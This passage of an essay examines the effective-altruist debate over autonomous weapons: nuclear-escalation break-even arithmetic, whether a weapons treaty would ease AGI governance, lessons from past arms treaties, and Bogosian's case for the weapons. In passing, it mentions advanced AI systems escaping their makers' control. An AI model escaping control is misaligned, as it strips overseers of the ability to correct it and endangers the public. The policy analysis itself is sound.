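- with human soldiers: N + PnM
- with machines: PyM
- extra deaths from using machines: (Py − Pn)M − N

The post gave the last expression as (Py − Pn)(M − N), and a commenter corrected it. In the mistaken version, machines cause a net loss of life whenever they raise the chance of nuclear war at all. In the correct version, machines save the N soldiers for certain, so they are worse only if they raise that chance by more than N ÷ M.

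The break-even point is very low. Aguirre estimated that a large nuclear war would kill between one and seven billion people in its first year. If autonomous weapons save 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill one billion people, the benefit is canceled once the weapons raise the chance of nuclear war by 50,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000, which is 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 20,000.

Bogosian started from a larger estimate of lives saved. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts that involved states. If automation cut that number by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over thirty years. The break-even rise in risk is then 0.065 percentage points over that period, or about one chance in 1,500.

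Aguirre cited estimates of between 0.5% and 20% for the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, and asked what would follow if autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth. The lowest figures give a rise of 0.05 percentage points and 500,000 expected deaths, slightly fewer than the number of lives Bogosian estimated the weapons would save. The highest give roughly 150 million deaths. Bogosian used values near the middle and got 40 million. He admitted that the risk of nuclear war mattered much more than some of the direct effects he had discussed, but he thought a rise of a tenth was too pessimistic.

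The two men broadly agreed on the arithmetic but disagreed about whether the weapons raise the chance of nuclear war at all. If autonomous weapons instead lowered that chance by 0.005 points, they would save another 50,000 lives on average. Bogosian argued that a lower threshold for fighting could bring more small clashes without making large wars more likely. He thought a clash that destroys machines is less likely to escalate than one that kills soldiers. He also asked how weapons could seem free of risk to the people who use them and still cause dangerous escalation. One answer is that leaders misjudge risks, especially with a weapon that nobody has used in a major war.

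### Evidence on escalation

Nobody can measure a change of 0.065 points in a probability when estimates of that probability differ by a factor of 40. At best, researchers can ask whether autonomous weapons raise or lower it, often with wargames.

Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, used a wargame at RAND, an American research organisation. In the game, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. DefenceTalk's summary of the report, which has the same title, suggests a reason. Deterrence used to depend mainly on people understanding each other, but autonomous systems add relationships in which misunderstandings can start. The result supports Aguirre, but a wargame is an invented crisis with few players, and Wong and colleagues recommended testing more scenarios.

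Scharre agrees with Aguirre here. As Aguirre notes, Scharre's dissertation concluded that widespread use of fully autonomous weapons would probably undermine stability, because the weapons might kill people when nobody intended it. He could reject the film and still fear the weapons without contradicting himself, since a few machines firing by mistake in a crisis could be enough to start a war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a wider set of fears about military AI, including "flash wars" and governments misreading how AI has changed the balance of power.

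Other research gives Aguirre less support. A RAND study for the US Air Force found that a single technology usually helps deterrence fail but is not the main cause. The danger was greatest when several technologies together worsened the classic causes of failure. In July 2025 RAND researchers went further and judged that AI might on balance make the world more stable. But they assessed AI as a whole, so they could be right even if autonomous weapons make the world less stable.

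This evidence gives some reason to worry about speed in a crisis, but it does not show that autonomous weapons raise the overall chance of nuclear war. How much evidence Aguirre needs depends on how many lives the weapons save. Suppose someone thinks it 60% likely that the weapons raise the chance of nuclear war by 0.1 percentage points and 40% likely that they lower it by the same amount. The expected effect is a rise of 0.02 percentage points. That is four times the break-even point if the weapons save 50,000 soldiers, but less than a third of the break-even point if they save Bogosian's 650,000 lives.

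Maas and colleagues also thought nuclear weapons were the more likely route from military AI to a global catastrophe, but many of the dangers they described don't involve autonomous weapons. AI could feed false information to leaders, help hackers attack nuclear command systems, or leave commanders less time to decide. Few governments seemed interested in letting AI launch nuclear weapons. The clearest danger from autonomous vehicles was at sea, where cheap naval drones might track the submarines a country relies on to retaliate, which might tempt an enemy to strike first.

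Aguirre's argument about mass killing mainly concerns small weapons that target people, such as slaughterbots, while his argument about escalation also covers ships, aircraft and underwater vehicles, including drones that hunt submarines. A ban on weapons that target people, which the Institute asked for in 2021, would address the danger of mass killing but leave much of the danger of escalation.

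### Catastrophe, extinction and risk factor

A slaughterbot attack that killed 100,000 people would be among the worst atrocities since 1945, but it would not be a global catastrophe by Maas's definition. A large nuclear war would be, though it is less clear whether it would also end humanity. Maas and colleagues cite some analyses in which humanity survives a war that kills more than 90% of the world's people, and others in which the survivors slowly decline or rebuild a much worse society.

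Autonomous weapons could also cause an existential catastrophe without killing most people. One commenter on Aguirre's post suggested that the weapons might keep dictatorships in power without popular support, making a lasting global tyranny more likely. The commenter thought this could be one of their most troubling consequences, but added that the same reasoning might be an even stronger argument for working on surveillance or global governance.

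Autonomous weapons are a risk factor for nuclear war, so the extinction risk they add through it is the rise in the chance of war multiplied by the chance that such a war ends humanity. Suppose they raise the chance of a war that kills a billion people by 0.1 percentage points, and one such war in a hundred leads to extinction. The expected toll is a million deaths, which is a strong reason to act for anyone who gives priority to people alive today, but the added risk of extinction is only 0.001 percentage points. On 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale, removing that risk would score 8 points for importance. Making AGI safe would score 14 if it cut the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, which would make it a thousand times as important.

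## Would an agreement on autonomous weapons make AGI easier to govern?

Autonomous weapons probably add little to the risk of human extinction, even if they make nuclear war slightly more likely. Someone who ranks AGI first could therefore agree that the weapons are dangerous and still leave the problem to others. The Future of Life Institute answered that a treaty on the weapons would make a later agreement on AGI more likely. Aguirre put this argument ahead of his other two in 2020 and thought it particularly important to longtermists. The institute's official position includes it under the heading "An Early Test for AI Arms Race Avoidance & Value Alignment". On a podcast from the institute, the host, Lucas Perry, asked Scharre whether regulating the weapons mattered for aligning AI in the long term.

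### The argument step by step

Aguirre did not number his premises, but the argument has five steps:

1. Making AGI safe will take agreements between rival powers, including their militaries.
2. The methods and institutions for such agreements will not appear quickly or from nowhere, so governments need practice and a precedent.
3. Autonomous weapons raise many of the same problems as AGI.
4. They are the easiest case for military powers to agree on, because AI researchers and the public already oppose them.
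5. Success with the weapons would therefore make an agreement on AGI more likely.

The argument appeals to people who rank AGI first because a small effect on a very large risk can outweigh a large effect on a small one:

**cut in extinction risk = rise in the chance of an AGI agreement × cut in risk if there is such an agreement**

Suppose a weapons treaty raises the chance of an AGI agreement by two percentage points, and an AGI agreement would cut the risk of extinction by five points. The treaty would then cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 points. Preventing a 0.1-point rise in the chance of a large nuclear war, as in the earlier example, would cut the risk of extinction by 0.001 points, a hundredth as much.

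These numbers are invented, and Aguirre gave none of his own for the effect on AGI, but they illustrate how much the result depends on the last step. If a weapons treaty lowered the chance of an AGI agreement by two percentage points, it would do a hundred times more harm through AGI than good by preventing nuclear war.

### Will AGI come from the military?

Aguirre also published his post on LessWrong, a discussion site where many users worry about AGI. Ben Pace and Oliver Habryka, who both worked on the site, were among the first to reply. Pace expected that a treaty would not meaningfully improve either the military use of AI or the development of AGI.

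One of his reasons was that AGI might not come from military work. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful system would come from science and engineering, or from a company trying to build profitable services. He did not think treaties about warfare were the right tool for governing such a system.

Aguirre agreed that this could happen. If AGI developed slowly, or firmly in the private sector, work on weapons would set less of a precedent, and bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would matter more. Since nobody knew how AGI would develop, he thought planning for several scenarios made sense. Pace's 30% estimate by itself only slightly weakens the argument, because it lowers the invented 0.1-point benefit to 0.07. Someone who thought the commercial route was 95% likely would have much less reason to care about the precedent.

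Both men were partly right. Companies build the most capable AI systems and sell them mainly to civilians, but governments have also intervened. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes how in 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the US Department of War, ordered his department to designate the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. Hours later, its rival OpenAI announced a deal with the department that ruled out using OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Transformer thought these limits looked weak on closer inspection. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*, the conflict with Anthropic was over the use of AI in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

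The dispute supports Aguirre's premise that militaries will have a say in how people use and govern advanced AI. The two problems are also more closely linked than they were in 2020, because the companies trying to build AGI now have to decide what their models may do in weapons. But the dispute was between a government and its own suppliers, so it isn't direct evidence that rival governments would find AGI easier to discuss after signing a weapons treaty.

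Scharre connects the two problems without relying on precedent. He told interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that human control over warfare was "absolutely essential" for a safe transition to more powerful AI. An AI system that escaped its makers' control would presumably be more dangerous if armies had already given software control of their weapons. Keeping weapons away from such a system would make one kind of failure less harmful, but it wouldn't help anyone build a system that does what people want.

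### How much practice would carry over

Aguirre listed seven similarities between autonomous weapons and AGI. Races to build either are natural and dangerous. Militaries and national governments will inevitably be involved with the weapons, and with AGI, government involvement is likely and military involvement possible. Both technologies raise questions about who is responsible, are likely to bring secrecy, and may behave unpredictably or escape control. Early versions of either are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later versions because they are competent.

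He thought existing AI bodies could not provide the same practice. The OECD and standards organisations leave out military matters to make agreement easier, so they avoid the questions of national power that would dominate the worst kind of AGI race. A weapons treaty would force governments to deal with those questions.

Some of the similarities are technical. An autonomous weapon that can refuse a commander's illegal orders is a machine that disobeys people, but with one that can't refuse, a commander who wants to commit an atrocity no longer has to worry that soldiers will refuse. AI safety researchers face a similar choice when they decide how far an advanced system should defer to its users.

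Technical researchers on LessWrong were less impressed. One found the post persuasive but said it would not change his own work, because he saw no topic in technical AI safety that autonomous weapons made more relevant. Aguirre suggested one such topic, whether a system can be predictable to its owner and still hard for an enemy to exploit. Another commenter replied that this hardly mattered for AGI, because he thought that if researchers had to align an AGI while fighting an adversary, they would already have lost.

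The two problems may differ most in how compliance can be checked. A third commenter pointed out that universities, makers of farm drones and Amazon were all working on the same navigation software as the arms industry. A country or a criminal gang could add a gun or a small bomb to a civilian drone. Developers of the most advanced AI need enormous numbers of specialised chips. Aguirre has discussed a way to monitor computation in large, known clusters, which he thought would be fairly easy to tell apart from gaming or cryptocurrency mining. Inspectors could count chips in a data centre, but looking for slaughterbots would teach them little about how to do it. The diplomats' experience of negotiating about AI with generals and engineers in the room would carry over.

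Bogosian wrote in the comments on Aguirre's post that the aim was to prepare for the safe development of AGI, not for a ban on it. He thought armies that had to make autonomous weapons reliable would learn something useful about AI safety, and that banning the weapons would give up that chance. Aguirre answered that hardly anyone wanted to ban every autonomous weapon, so armies could still practise on non-lethal systems and on defences. He thought the real opportunity was for rival states to decide together which decisions people may hand over to machines.

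Bogosian's objection has weakened since then, because more people now want to ban AGI, or at least its most powerful forms. Aguirre, for example, argues against developing superhuman general-purpose AI in his later essay *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*. A treaty that bans a whole class of machines is a closer precedent for that goal than for the safe development Bogosian had in mind.

### Are autonomous weapons the easiest case?

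In 2020 Aguirre called autonomous weapons the "easiest possible opportunity" for military powers to cooperate. The weapons were deeply unpopular, and no strong interest group was pushing for them. When the Institute polled leading AI researchers on its Asilomar principles, the one against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons got the most support. In a public survey, 61% opposed the weapons and 22% supported them. In a European poll, 73% wanted a treaty to prohibit them.

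This evidence is weaker than it looks. Aguirre acknowledged that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had commissioned both public surveys, and that most people knew little about the weapons and might easily change their minds. The researchers had endorsed a principle against an arms race, not a treaty. A commenter mentioned another survey, in which AI researchers were more willing to work for the US Department of Defense than the public debate suggested. Someone pointed out in reply that few researchers had answered it and that it had not asked about autonomous weapons.

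Bogosian disagreed that autonomous weapons were the easiest case for coordination. He argued that defence companies might lobby for them and that national security needs could override public opinion. He thought military powers would find it easier to coordinate on civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connectivity. He wrote that AI weapons looked relatively easy for the moment, but "that will change in proportion to their battlefield utility".

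Aguirre replied that "to first approximation, nobody cares" about an international agreement on something like internet connectivity. An agreement that governments could easily reach might have little value. He wanted to show that they could agree on something that matters to their armed forces.

This reply points to a difficulty in his own argument, because an agreement that is easy enough for states to reach may be too easy to show whether they could govern AGI. Aguirre wanted states to start with weapons that are open to abuse and offer major powers little real military advantage, such as slaughterbots. That makes sense if the goal is to prevent massacres, but a government that gives up a weapon it hardly wants has not shown that it would give up AGI, which it might expect to decide who dominates the world.

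Events since 2020 bear most directly on this premise, and they favour Bogosian. Drones have become central to the war in Ukraine. Founders Pledge reports that news of a US Autonomous Warfare Command came in April 2026, and such a command would not have been worth setting up for weapons of little military value. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) explains part of the weapons' appeal. Machines can already replace soldiers in many battlefield roles, which reduces an attacker's casualties and so makes an offensive war politically easier to wage. An agreement on these weapons would no longer be easy to reach, though it may still be easier than one on AGI.

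Simmons-Edler and colleagues also think that autonomous weapons threaten the free exchange of ideas in AI research. If they are right, an arms race could make AGI harder to govern even if a treaty would not have set a useful precedent. Researchers in rival countries can't discuss safety with each other if their governments treat the work as a military secret.

### Do agreements lead to more agreements?

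Pace thought a weapons treaty might do harm by using up the goodwill of countries and companies that a later agreement on AGI would need. Aguirre saw no reason to believe in a "finite supply" of goodwill. He expected each agreement to make others easier by creating precedents and mechanisms for them. He would choose a sensible treaty on powerful AI over a weapons treaty if he had to, but he doubted that anyone faced that choice. He admitted that he could be wrong and that treaties might be more like lawmaking, where a party has limited political capital.

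Pace then explained that he meant goodwill between regulators and the people they regulate. If governments imposed a pointless and costly rule on military AI, companies would expect more such rules and fight the next one. This claim is narrower than his first, and it could be true even if Aguirre is right about a virtuous cycle between governments. Diplomats could become more willing to negotiate while companies become less willing to cooperate.

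Both sides turned to older treaties for evidence. Aguirre thought critics should compare a weapons treaty with other arms control agreements, in which militaries promise each other not to make or buy certain weapons, and not with ordinary business regulation. He thought the best comparisons were the biological weapons and outer space treaties, which he called "almost unreservedly good". He argued that they had made the world more stable and left the biotechnology and space industries healthy. Bogosian suggested the landmine treaty as a comparison, since a mine is technically an autonomous weapon that kills whoever steps on it.

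| Treaty | What its members gave up | Did the US, Russia and China join? | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Nuclear weapons in orbit, military bases on the Moon | Yes | None on satellites |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Making and stockpiling biological weapons | Yes | No inspections |
| Landmine treaty (1997) | Anti-personnel mines | No | Members report on themselves |

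The Biological Weapons Convention shows that bitter rivals can agree to give up a whole class of weapons, but also that such a promise may achieve little without inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after joining, and that other countries found out only when defectors told them. Diplomats tried to add verification to the convention in the 1990s, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (Giordano, 2025) argues that the governance of biological weapons is falling behind the technology.

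The convention's members also gave up less than it might seem. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969, when the Nixon administration considered them militarily useless. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, notes that such weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. A drone that can pick out a single soldier does not have that drawback. Countries would be even more tempted to build AGI, and a single country that cheated might cause a catastrophe. A commenter on the EA Forum raised the problem of cheating with drones too, arguing that a country can develop them in secret more easily than nuclear or chemical weapons and that its rivals would know this.

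There is some evidence that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention eased a later agreement. Its members promised to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, and in 1993 they opened the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature, this time with inspections. That fits Aguirre's idea of practice quite well, because governments returned to a closely related problem and fixed a weakness in their earlier treaty. But this took 21 years, which is longer than many people who fear AGI think they have.

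Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about the Outer Space Treaty. One had investigated it a few years earlier for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The legal experts he spoke to found it so ambiguous that none expected it to hold up in the long run. It also made private property on asteroids or the Moon nearly impossible, which discouraged companies. He accepted that it had probably helped keep weapons out of space, but he wasn't sure this had made nuclear deterrence safer.

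Aguirre replied that diplomats wrote the treaty in 1967, two years before the first Moon landing. He blamed later governments for failing to update it, and asked how the outcome could have been better if the talks between Washington and Moscow had broken down. The counterargument was that lawmakers should expect nobody to update a law they pass, because abolishing a rule is much harder than making one. AI is changing much faster than space travel did, so a definition of autonomy adopted today might be out of date before an AGI treaty could borrow it.

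Aguirre thought the landmine treaty was a good thing but called it the wrong comparison. It is a poor model for AGI, because the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and an AGI agreement without them would achieve little. Yet it may be the clearest case of one agreement helping the next. Campaigners and friendly governments negotiated it outside the UN's usual forums, then used the same approach to ban cluster munitions in 2008. The approach worked again for a similar weapon and largely the same willing states, but the three big powers still stayed out. Since 2025, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia.

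The Cold War is a better example of rivals moving from one agreement to another. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed AI treaty, the speaker points to the series of nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which over the years cut stockpiles and stopped certain tests and types of missile. The series alone can't show whether each agreement made the next one easier or whether relations improved for other reasons and made all of them possible.

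The talk also draws on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Governments can already use these as precedents for an AGI treaty and as proof that rivals can restrain themselves. A treaty on autonomous weapons would add a precedent about AI, which might help with definitions and with finding the right experts.

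In *Taming the Terminator*, Chang draws a more modest lesson from past arms control. He sees large geopolitical obstacles to comprehensive rules on AI weapons and prefers gradual progress through bans on particular weapons and non-binding measures. Such steps could give governments some of the practice Aguirre wanted, though a small step would also set a weaker precedent.

### What a bad agreement would do

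Habryka's main concern was the quality of the rules. International agreements have to be simple and easy to check because the parties don't trust each other, and he thought autonomous weapons might be too complicated for such rules to help. He and Pace doubted the proposal to keep a human in the loop. Pace imagined an office worker who presses a confirm button every time without understanding what the machine's decision is based on. Such a weapon would comply with the rule but be almost as dangerous as it would be without the human. Pace compared trying to draw a line between autonomous and other weapons to writing a law against fake news on social media.

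Aguirre granted that drawing the line was hard but did not think this made it pointless. When the Institute brought experts together to discuss what states might do, they came up with "all sorts of good ideas". His post included several, such as banning a few well-defined classes of weapon and agreeing on how to track the rest and identify who had used them. This list of options fell short of the worked-out proposal that Pace and Habryka wanted to see before a campaign.

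Habryka also held that most regulation does more harm than good, so the Institute should have to show that the regulation it wanted would be an exception. Aguirre answered that having no policy is also a policy. The US military and others would adopt some rules for autonomous weapons whatever the Institute did, and he thought those rules were likely to be worse without advice from people who understood AI. Habryka replied that his point still held if you replaced "policy" with "regulation", because the Institute was still asking for more regulation.

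Aguirre's answer is stronger for weapons than it would be for most products. Armies already write rules for their own weapons, and some restraints make sense for a country only if its rivals accept them too. But Aguirre's answer doesn't show that the Institute's preferred treaty would be better than what armies would do anyway, which is what Habryka had asked for.

Habryka then argued that the precedent could also make AGI harder to govern. Many of the people campaigning on autonomous weapons would later ask governments to regulate AGI. If they backed a bad rule now, or won support with viral videos and strong rhetoric, governments and researchers would trust them less when it mattered more. He therefore found the idea of a test case less compelling, since the Institute itself could fail the test.

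Little has happened so far to support this fear. In 2023, after the Institute had campaigned against autonomous weapons for eight years, thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed its call for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Aguirre later described "huge activity" on AI standards and governance, and credited the wider AI safety community with much of it. The companies did not pause, and nobody knows how much more the Institute would have achieved without *Slaughterbots*. The activity also began without a weapons treaty, so governments did not need that precedent to start working on domestic AI rules, though they may still need it to reach agreements with their rivals.

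An agreement could also do harm by being too weak. In *Does AI Safety (and the Effective Altruist Technocracy) Need More of a Grassroots?*, written on the day the company founders' letter to the UN came out in August 2017, Freitas-Groff (2017) feared that states at the UN would reject a ban and adopt something that left the world as unprepared for killer AI as it had been for nuclear weapons. His remedy was public pressure. A reader objected that a mass movement might antagonise AI researchers, and that the field was young and research could still reduce uncertainty. Freitas-Groff doubted that public pressure would do net harm even if it angered some researchers, but he found the second point plausible. He suggested supporting groups such as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, where he saw less uncertainty, and perhaps holding off on a mass movement about AGI.

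Aguirre did not claim that a failure over weapons would damage later talks on AGI, but his argument suggests that it could. If a success would show governments that rivals can agree on AI, a failure might convince them that rivals can't, and a weak treaty might persuade them that they had already dealt with the problem. Pessimists have an example in November 2026, when states failed to agree on a negotiating mandate. It is a poor guide to AGI, though, because the weapons talks need consensus among more than a hundred countries, while a first agreement on AGI might need only the United States and China.

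## Why did some effective altruists think opposing these weapons was a mistake?

Many critics of the Future of Life Institute's campaign thought that it would do little good or that a treaty would be badly drafted. Kyle Bogosian thought even a successful campaign would be a mistake, because he believed autonomous weapons would probably do more good than harm. He already held this view when he argued with Aguirre about drone swarms and nuclear war in 2020.

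Bogosian first made this case in 2017, shortly after the company founders wrote to the UN. In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, he told effective altruists to put no effort into a ban. He had served in a field artillery unit, and he disclosed that he had just started on a research proposal for the Army Research Office, though he said he had formed his opinions before that. In November 2019 he posted a much longer version, *On AI weapons*, under his forum name, kbog.

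In the second post, Bogosian concluded that the weapons are more likely to be a good development than a bad one, though he thought a reasonable person could be neutral. He argued that anyone who still objects should work directly for an international treaty and stop stirring up hostility to the weapons in Western countries. He also argued that people should worry less about accidents and moral dilemmas than about who would control the weapons in a struggle for power inside a country.

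It is hard to tell how many effective altruists agreed. One reader of the 2019 post accepted 95% of it and urged that it be sent to a journal. A blogger who had written about the subject a week before the 2017 post said that Bogosian and others had moved him somewhat from his original position. But most commenters on the 2017 post disagreed with important parts of it.

### Blame and accidents

A common objection to autonomous weapons is that nobody is responsible when a machine kills the wrong person. Bogosian thought people who made this objection misunderstood how armies work. In an artillery bombardment, an observer requests fire on a position, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, and a gun crew fires at the angle it receives. No single person decides whether the killing is moral. When a bombardment goes wrong, the blame often falls on a commander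 who had poor procedures. If a machine replaced the gun crew, an army could still punish the commander who authorised it, the mechanics who neglected it, the officials who bought it without proper checks, or the manufacturer.

A reader doubted that anyone would be held accountable. The International Criminal Court has a poor record of convicting war criminals, and neither the cluster bombing of Laos nor the use of Agent Orange in Vietnam led to major trials. Bogosian answered that critics had to show that accountability would be worse with machines than with soldiers, and that if there is hardly any now, there is nothing to lose.

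This is a good reply to the claim that machines would create a new kind of impunity. But it is easier to establish who shot a prisoner than why software misidentified a farmer as a soldier. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that decisions nobody can inspect may obscure who was at fault. Bogosian's long list of people to punish could make this worse, because each can blame the others.

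He gave little weight to the view that it is wrong in itself for a machine to kill a person. Borrowing an example from the law professor Ken Anderson, he imagined an official telling a victim that an autonomous weapon would have spared her but offended her dignity. His calculations of the number of deaths need not persuade people who hold that view.

Bogosian argued that armies' self-interest would guard against accidents. He reasoned that no army would adopt a machine that shot its own side, and that a machine that can tell a friendly uniform from an enemy one should also be able to tell an enemy uniform from civilian clothes. This reasoning fails where fighters wear no uniform. An army also has a stronger reason to protect its own soldiers than to protect foreign civilians. Bogosian accepted that fighting insurgents among civilians would be one of the hardest tasks for AI, and he thought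 it made no military sense to use machines for it until they were very competent.

His main example was the Phalanx gun on warships, which had killed two people in accidents. Attacks and collisions had killed 71 of about a thousand crew on four American ships that carried it. Replacing their nine Phalanx guns with 18 hand-operated ones would have put another 36 sailors on board, and at the same death rate about 2.5 of them would have died. The Phalanx therefore seems to have saved lives, but the difference is only about half a death. It also rarely has civilians near its targets, so the example is weak evidence about a drone that hunts people in a city.

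Recent experience suggests that armies may not wait for accurate machines. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* about Lavender, software that had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, although they knew the software was wrong in about a tenth of cases. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for analysts.

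Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, since people approved the strikes. It is also unclear from the officers' account whether using the software led to more civilian deaths than relying on human analysts would have, because they said the army had decided to accept many more civilian deaths per strike. But if the officers are right, an army at war adopted a system that it knew often made mistakes about whom to kill.

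The average number of mistakes may also be the wrong measure. A commenter in 2017 expected machines to make fewer small errors than soldiers but to raise the chance of a very large one, as trading software did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Bogosian replied that soldiers also behave unpredictably and commit war crimes. That is true, but many copies of one program might all make the same mistake at once, which soldiers rarely do.

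### How much more war would cancel the benefit?

Machines that replace soldiers save the soldiers' lives, but they may also make it politically easier to start a war. Bogosian was suspicious of this objection because it applies equally to body armour and medics, which nobody wants to ban, but he still thought the effect was worth calculating.

Bogosian's first attempt, in 2017, drew on a paper he had written as an undergraduate about the expected costs and benefits of war. Assuming that half of war deaths are civilian, he found that robots would raise total casualties only if governments saw the difference between losing soldiers and losing equally good machines as more than a third of the total cost of a war. He thought either outcome was possible, with robots doing more good in wars of national defence and more harm in foreign interventions.

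The 2019 version is simpler. Suppose a typical war kills 100 people, and 50 of them are civilians. If machines do all the fighting, the same war kills only the 50 civilians, so there would have to be more than two such wars in place of one before total deaths rose. In general:

**break-even increase in the number of wars = 1 ÷ civilian share of deaths**

If three quarters of the dead are civilians, the break-even point is 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33, so total deaths rise if wars become more than a third more frequent. Bogosian thought even an increase of that size was unlikely. He collected figures for recent wars, and the break-even points they give vary enormously.

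| War | Civilian share of deaths | Total deaths rise if such wars multiply by more than |
|---|---|---|
| Falklands, 1982 | 0.3% | 300 |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 8–17% | 5.9–12.5 |
| Donbas, up to 2019 | 25% | 4 |
| War against Islamic State | 28% | 3.6 |
| Bosnia, 1992–95 | 40% | 2.5 |
| Georgia, 2008 | 53% | 1.9 |
| Lebanon, 1982 | 50–80% | 1.25–2 |

One reader wanted Bogosian to give more weight to wars with more victims. He answered that the Iran-Iraq War would then dominate the average, and estimates of its death toll vary widely. The change would probably have helped his argument, because by his figures civilians made up only 10% to 40% of the dead in that war.

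Indirect deaths matter more. The table counts people who died in the fighting, but war also kills people by destroying hospitals and water supplies. Bogosian cites a report suggesting that the Gulf War may eventually have killed several hundred thousand civilians. With 300,000 civilian deaths and about 115,000 military deaths, the civilian share becomes 72%, and the break-even point falls from at least 5.9 to 1.4. He replied that anyone who counts indirect deaths from war must also count them for the alternatives, such as economic sanctions. That is fair, but counting indirect deaths on both sides makes the result much less certain than his table of battle deaths suggests.

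The formula also assumes that both armies replace all their soldiers with machines. In many recent wars, only the richer side could have afforded to. Bogosian's figures for the Iraq War are 4,800 deaths among the American-led coalition, 35,000 among Iraqi fighters and 100,000 among civilians. If machines had replaced every coalition soldier and nothing else had changed, the total would have fallen from 139,800 to 135,000. A 3.6% rise in the number of such wars would cancel that benefit, whereas the original formula allows a rise of 40%.

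Civilian deaths also would not deter the richer country's leaders in the way he expected, because most of the civilians killed in an overseas war are foreigners. He found it hard to see why a nation would become much keener on war when it would still face high civilian casualties.

Two further assumptions are that machines kill as many civilians as soldiers do, and that wars stay the same size. Both affect the number of civilians who die in each war, so one correction covers them:

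**break-even increase in the number of wars = 1 ÷ (civilian share × change in civilian deaths per war)**

If half of the dead are civilians and each automated war kills 50% more of them, wars need to become only a third more frequent for total deaths to rise. If each automated war kills 20% fewer civilians, wars would have to become two and a half times as frequent. Bogosian expected machines to be slightly more ethical than soldiers, since they feel no anger or fatigue and would not commit rape. He admitted that the evidence on accidents was unclear.

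His own account of Iraq and Afghanistan suggests that wars would not stay the same size. He wrote that fear of casualties did little to prevent the invasions but greatly hindered the long campaigns against insurgents that followed. If so, automation might not cause many new wars, but it could prolong existing ones, and civilians would go on dying in them.

Bogosian also argued that more of these overseas wars might be a good thing. He thought efforts to stabilise a country after an invasion were good at least half the time. He argued that the American withdrawal from Iraq in 2011 had helped Islamic State to grow, and cited polls from between 2006 and 2009 in which most Afghans supported foreign troops. One reader called this biased in favour of Western intervention, and pointed out that the Taliban still controlled half of Afghanistan after about twenty years of war and 38,000 civilian deaths.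 They took the rest in 2021. Even the admirer who agreed with 95% of the post warned that people who wanted a ban would never accept his premise.

Bogosian's claim holds up fairly well for wars between two modern armies, because both sides would save soldiers and only a large increase in fighting would cancel the benefit. When a rich country intervenes in a poor one, the claim depends almost entirely on whether such interventions do good. Neither Bogosian nor the readers who disagreed with him offered a measurement of how much more often governments fight when they risk fewer soldiers.

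### Campaigning in the West alone

Bogosian's second conclusion was that activism had harmful side effects. After protests by its employees, Google had left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to find targets for strikes under human control. Fifty-seven scientists had also called for a boycott of a South Korean university over its new centre for military AI, though the university denied that it would work on autonomous weapons. Bogosian objected that this pressure fell mostly on democracies, whose military strength he thought the world needed against Russia and China. He also feared that it would make a treaty less likely, since rivals have less reason to sign one if they expect the West to restrain itself anyway.

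The American government has not held back much since then. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, the US defence budget grew by more than 13% to $1 trillion for 2026, and the defence secretary ordered changes to buy new weapons faster. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic that year also suggests little restraint. Western activism may have made some engineers unwilling to work for the Pentagon, but there is little sign that it changed the balance of power.

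The treaty route Bogosian preferred has not gone well, and Western reluctance is part of the reason. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that at a 2026 summit on military AI in Spain, the United States and Israel refused to sign a joint declaration, as did China and Russia. His advice is also difficult to follow, because democratic governments rarely pursue arms control unless voters care about it, and it's hard to make voters care about a weapon without making them dislike it.

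### Soldiers can refuse

People who commented on Bogosian's 2017 post raised the problem of dictators, and at first he dismissed it.

Geoffrey Miller asked what would happen if a president lost an election but kept the launch codes for an "invincible robot army". Human soldiers and bodyguards would escort the president out of the White House because they were raised and trained to respect elections, but robots might remove the bodyguards instead. Lee Sharkey thought that a regime with such weapons would no longer need any agreement with the people it rules, and could crush all dissent. Another commenter cited Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist who studies peaceful resistance. Protest movements often win when police, soldiers and officials change sides, and robots can't be persuaded to do that.

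Bogosian replied that governments already outgun rebels, that riot police rarely use lethal force, and that most violent revolts do more harm than good. He granted that an army of robots with general intelligence would free a government from worrying about its soldiers' loyalty, but called this "a little too far out and speculative to make plans around".

Two years later he thought loyalty was the most important and most neglected question about the weapons. *On AI weapons* gave recent examples of why it matters. Soldiers who broke with their governments had helped the revolutions in Sudan and Armenia, which he dated to 2018, and in 2019 the police and army made Evo Morales step down as president of Bolivia. Weapons built to obey the leader would not have turned against him in any of the three countries.

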